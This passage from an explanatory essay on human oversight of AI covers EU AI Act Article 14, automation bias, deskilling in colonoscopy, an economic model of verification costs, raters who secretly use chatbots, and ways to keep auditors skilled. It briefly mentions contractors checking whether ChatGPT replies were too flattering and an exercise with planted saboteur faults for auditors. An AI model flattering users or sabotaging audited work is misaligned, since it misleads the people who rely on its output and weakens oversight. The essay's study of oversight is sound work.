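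### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers have some real control. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

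- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Some of Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. They became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output and doesn't require companies to measure how often they do.

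People can therefore have the power to override a system and rarely use it. Police in Durham, England, made the final decision about whether suspects went into custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its suggestions.

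Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

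The article covers systems in use, so it does not require people to rate training data, attack a model before launch or approve its release. It also does not settle who is liable when oversight fails.

As of October 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Legislators wanted to ease the burden on companies because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

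### Which tasks the arguments protect

People can set a standard without writing or applying all of it themselves. Bridgers and colleagues give the example of a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI system to follow. Carefully chosen people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different situations. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers. The people would decide whether the result was acceptable.

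The three arguments protect different parts of oversight work:

| Task | Argument from values | Argument from authority | Argument from liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whose preferences count | Protects only people's reports of their own preferences | Protects the choice | Requires the chooser to answer for it |
| Setting the standard | Protects people's approval of its aims | Protects its adoption if it binds others | Requires whoever adopts it to answer for it |
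| Rating each response | Protects a sample of considered choices | Does not protect it | Does not protect it if the developer answers for the labels |
| Attacking or investigating a model | Protects little, since most questions are factual | Protects decisions about scope and acceptable harm | Protects the power to stop the work |
| Approving a release | Protects the judgement of how much risk is acceptable | Protects the decision, or the rule that replaces it | Protects the decision if the approver can refuse |
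| Stopping a system in use | Protects little | Protects the right to overrule the system | Protects the task if the overseer has enough time and information |

The right person also differs between the arguments. Human values have to come from the people who hold them, authority from someone with a mandate, and accountability from someone who could have prevented the harm. A crowd worker who compares answers for an unknown client usually has no mandate and no control over how the client uses the label. The worker's rating informs the client about values only if the client wants to know the worker's own preferences, and even then a good model's prediction may be a better guide to those preferences than a hurried rating.

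## Whether people stay able to do the tasks they keep

A law or company rule can reserve a task for people but can't keep them good at it. Someone who almost never has to overrule an AI system may do it badly when they need to. The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem among operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### Practice that automation takes away

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest. In the plants Bainbridge discussed, that mostly meant watching the automatic controls and taking over if they failed.

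Taking over manual control requires skills that deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After enough time spent only watching, a formerly experienced operator may overshoot too. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though their skills have declined.

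Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. They learn its behavior by trying things and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the operators of her time were relying on skills they had gained in earlier years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled person needs to know the current situation. Operators who controlled a process manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over hasn't had that time. An auditor is in the same position if an AI system sends them one doubtful transcript out of thousands they haven't read.

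People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her argument fits some oversight tasks better than others. An auditor who waits for rare warnings is much like her operators. A rater who receives only the items an AI rater is unsure about gets more practice at hard items than before, but no longer sees the ordinary items that show what a normal answer looks like. That rater may also never find out which of their verdicts were right, because developers are least likely to have an answer key for hard items.

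### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around a similar worry. They compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs to have a person verify the result:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience

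Knowledge here means public knowledge plus a company's own data. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people. A company automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than a set budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks a company would automate minus the share it can afford to verify.

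For example, a company might have ten tasks, of which eight are cheap to automate, five are affordable to verify, and four are both. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but AI does four tasks that are too expensive to check, so the actual unchecked share is 0.4. The gap understates this share because it counts one verifiable task that AI can't do cheaply.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because AI takes over the junior work that trains future verifiers. They call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with an equation:

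change in experience = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × experience

E is time spent in education, W is routine work and P is deliberate practice. σ is how realistic the practice is, from 0 to 1, and d is how fast experience wears off. γ is the importance of theory relative to practical work, and δ sets the overall speed of learning. If γ is 0.3 and AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, experience eventually settles at about 38% of its former level, assuming people did no separate practice before or after. If practice is half as realistic as the job, replacing each lost hour of work would take two hours of practice.

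The other process is the "codifier's curse". When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data for its successor. Each expert still has reason to do this paid work, because someone else will sell the same knowledge if they refuse. The linguist who told Dzieza that models had outgrown his rubrics seems to have experienced the curse.

These equations are assumptions, not estimates from data. Catalini and colleagues support the loss of junior work with a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. These findings are about employment and don't show that fewer people will be able to verify AI's work in ten years.

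The equation assumes that time spent verifying AI output adds nothing to experience, which looks doubtful for oversight. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers became more accurate by checking facts. Catalini and colleagues could reply that fact-checking is routine work in their terms, because someone can measure whether the answer is right. The equation would then be most plausible for auditors who never learn whether their findings were correct.

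In the cost formula, inexperience also only makes verifiers slower, but an inexperienced verifier may instead approve bad work quickly. The formula's result also depends on pay. In one part of the paper, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If doubling someone's experience multiplies their pay by 2.8, each check takes half as long but costs 40% more. By the same formula, each check would cost less with a less experienced workforce, unless the shortage of experts pushed up everyone's pay.

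### Using AI to check AI

Catalini and colleagues' description of the cost of verification as "biologically bottlenecked" applies only to people working without AI. In their own model, AI can do the verifying, at a cost that falls towards zero as computing power grows. They still expect trouble because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. They represent this with a penalty that makes AI systems drift from what people want faster when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large and do not measure it.

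Shi and colleagues' results suggest that Gemini and Sonnet share some blind spots but far from all, since Gemini could have corrected about two thirds as many of Sonnet's mistakes as people could. A checker from Sonnet's own developer would presumably have been less useful.

AI help has also made some verification practical, including METR's investigation, though the AI agents made mistakes there. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are inherently easy to check, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge.

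Other outcomes take a long time to become known, no matter who does the checking. It may take months of use to learn whether a model was safe to release. The formula multiplies the wage by this whole period, because Catalini and colleagues count the time during which the verifier is responsible for an undetected error. It therefore assigns a very high cost to a five-minute judgement that takes two years to prove right or wrong. This may be a reasonable way to price insurance, but it is a poor measure of how much human work the judgement requires.

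Whether the gap widens therefore depends largely on how reliable AI checkers are. Someone has to be skilled enough to find that out.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

Some studies of colonoscopy have directly measured people's unaided skill after they started using AI. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The task resembles reading transcripts in which an AI system has highlighted passages, because in both cases most of the material is harmless and the important part is easy to miss.

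*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced, while doctors were getting used to the system.

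Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Statistical uncertainty alone means the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, though they are rare enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The later patients were somewhat younger, and a larger share were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations.

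A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

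| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Among the less experienced doctors, the rise from the first phase to the last almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

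Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks, a habit that could fade once the AI is gone. In an earlier experiment, Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help, which is some evidence for a mechanism.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it. Those doctors would have had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

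Two other studies are more encouraging about learning with AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, but weaker ones did not. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than conventionally trained doctors. The study compared only six doctors, so natural ability could explain the difference. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI necessarily deprives juniors of their training. A junior who examines the patient and sees what the AI marks may learn from both, whereas the missing junior loop concerns people who never get to do the work.

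### Raters who secretly use AI

A rater who lets a chatbot do the work can also lose practice, and the developer then loses an independent judgement without knowing it. Catalini and colleagues mention Mollick's 2024 description of "secret cyborgs", employees who hid their use of AI from their managers. By 2024 or soon afterwards, some data projects were removing raters they suspected of using AI.

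In September 2026, 404 Media reported that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). 404 Media had spoken to three contractors and obtained internal documents. The contractors' work included rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, for example checking whether they were too flattering. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Individual projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, but the report gives no count of dismissals, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

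Other contractors review the work for signs of AI. Their instructions forbid AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and all other AI tools, including Grammarly and translation tools. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and unusually fast work. They aren't supposed to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide their use of AI. Reviewers who rely on these signs will miss careful cheats, and they could also wrongly accuse an honest rater who works quickly or writes in set phrases.

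If human raters secretly copy the AI rater that a developer is testing, the AI will look better than it is, just as it would if they had been shown its suggestions. Taking the majority vote of three raters doesn't remove the problem. If each rater independently copies 30% of the time, at least two of the three votes come from the AI on about 22% of items. Raters may well use a different chatbot, which would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it, because AI models share some of their mistakes.

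Open use of AI is much easier to deal with than hidden use, because the developer can record what the rater saw and compare it with the rater's answer. A ban gives raters a reason to hide their use of AI. It also doesn't relieve time pressure, which is one reason they use it. The worker who told Dzieza about secretly using chatbots had seen the target time for each task fall by more than half. A developer who wants independent judgements has to pay raters for the time those judgements take.

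### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The equivalent for raters and auditors is to judge some items without AI help.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In the three months after AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI caused the decline, this regular unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Practice items should therefore have known answers, and raters should see those answers afterwards. Longer breaks from AI might also work better than alternating days, which would fit the Norwegian result, but neither study compared the two schedules.

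A developer can also use unaided items to measure whether skill is declining, but this takes many of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, the developer needs about 1,100 judgements before and 1,100 after. A single rater who does 20 a day would need 55 working days for each set. Ten raters could finish each set in six days, but the developer would then be measuring the group's accuracy and might miss one person who had got much worse.

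Seeded errors, which are faults planted for reviewers to find, are another way to give people practice, and they make watching less monotonous. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a real fault, adding 20 transcripts with planted faults gives the reviewer 21 faults to find instead of one. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making an automatic system fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. Using separate test items avoids some of this loss of trust if reviewers know the items exist. But when 20 of every 21 faults are planted, a reviewer may mistake a real one for a test.

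Developers already use simple planted items. The attention tests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* helped identify careless raters, but did not test whether planted items preserve skill. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur exercise could train auditors as well as test them, since the researchers know the answers and can explain what the auditor missed. Auditors would need varied exercises so that they don't learn to spot only the kinds of fault that researchers like to plant.

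Rotation could help with both attention and skill. Someone who spends part of the week writing code or choosing transcripts keeps the knowledge needed to judge an AI system's attempts. Rotating people away from a monitor every half hour would keep each turn within the limit on attention that Bainbridge describes. But if newcomers need 15 minutes to understand the situation, they spend half of every turn catching up, unless turns overlap. Rotation can also slow people down. The supermarket cashiers, for example, scanned faster when they did nothing else. None of this shows how much skill rotation would preserve among people who oversee AI.

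Paid training is the most direct replacement for lost junior work. Catalini and colleagues propose realistic simulations, which AI could generate cheaply and adapt to each learner. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, though fast reactions required an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. For an auditor, that might mean learning to ask which records are missing, or what else could explain a suspicious act. Jain and colleagues' raters improved, which is evidence that practice helps with fact-checking, but auditing an AI model is a very different skill.

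Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A company with permanent auditors has much more reason to make that investment than a data vendor that hires contractors for a few weeks, since the vendor's project may end before the training improves the work and the contractors can take the skill to a competitor.
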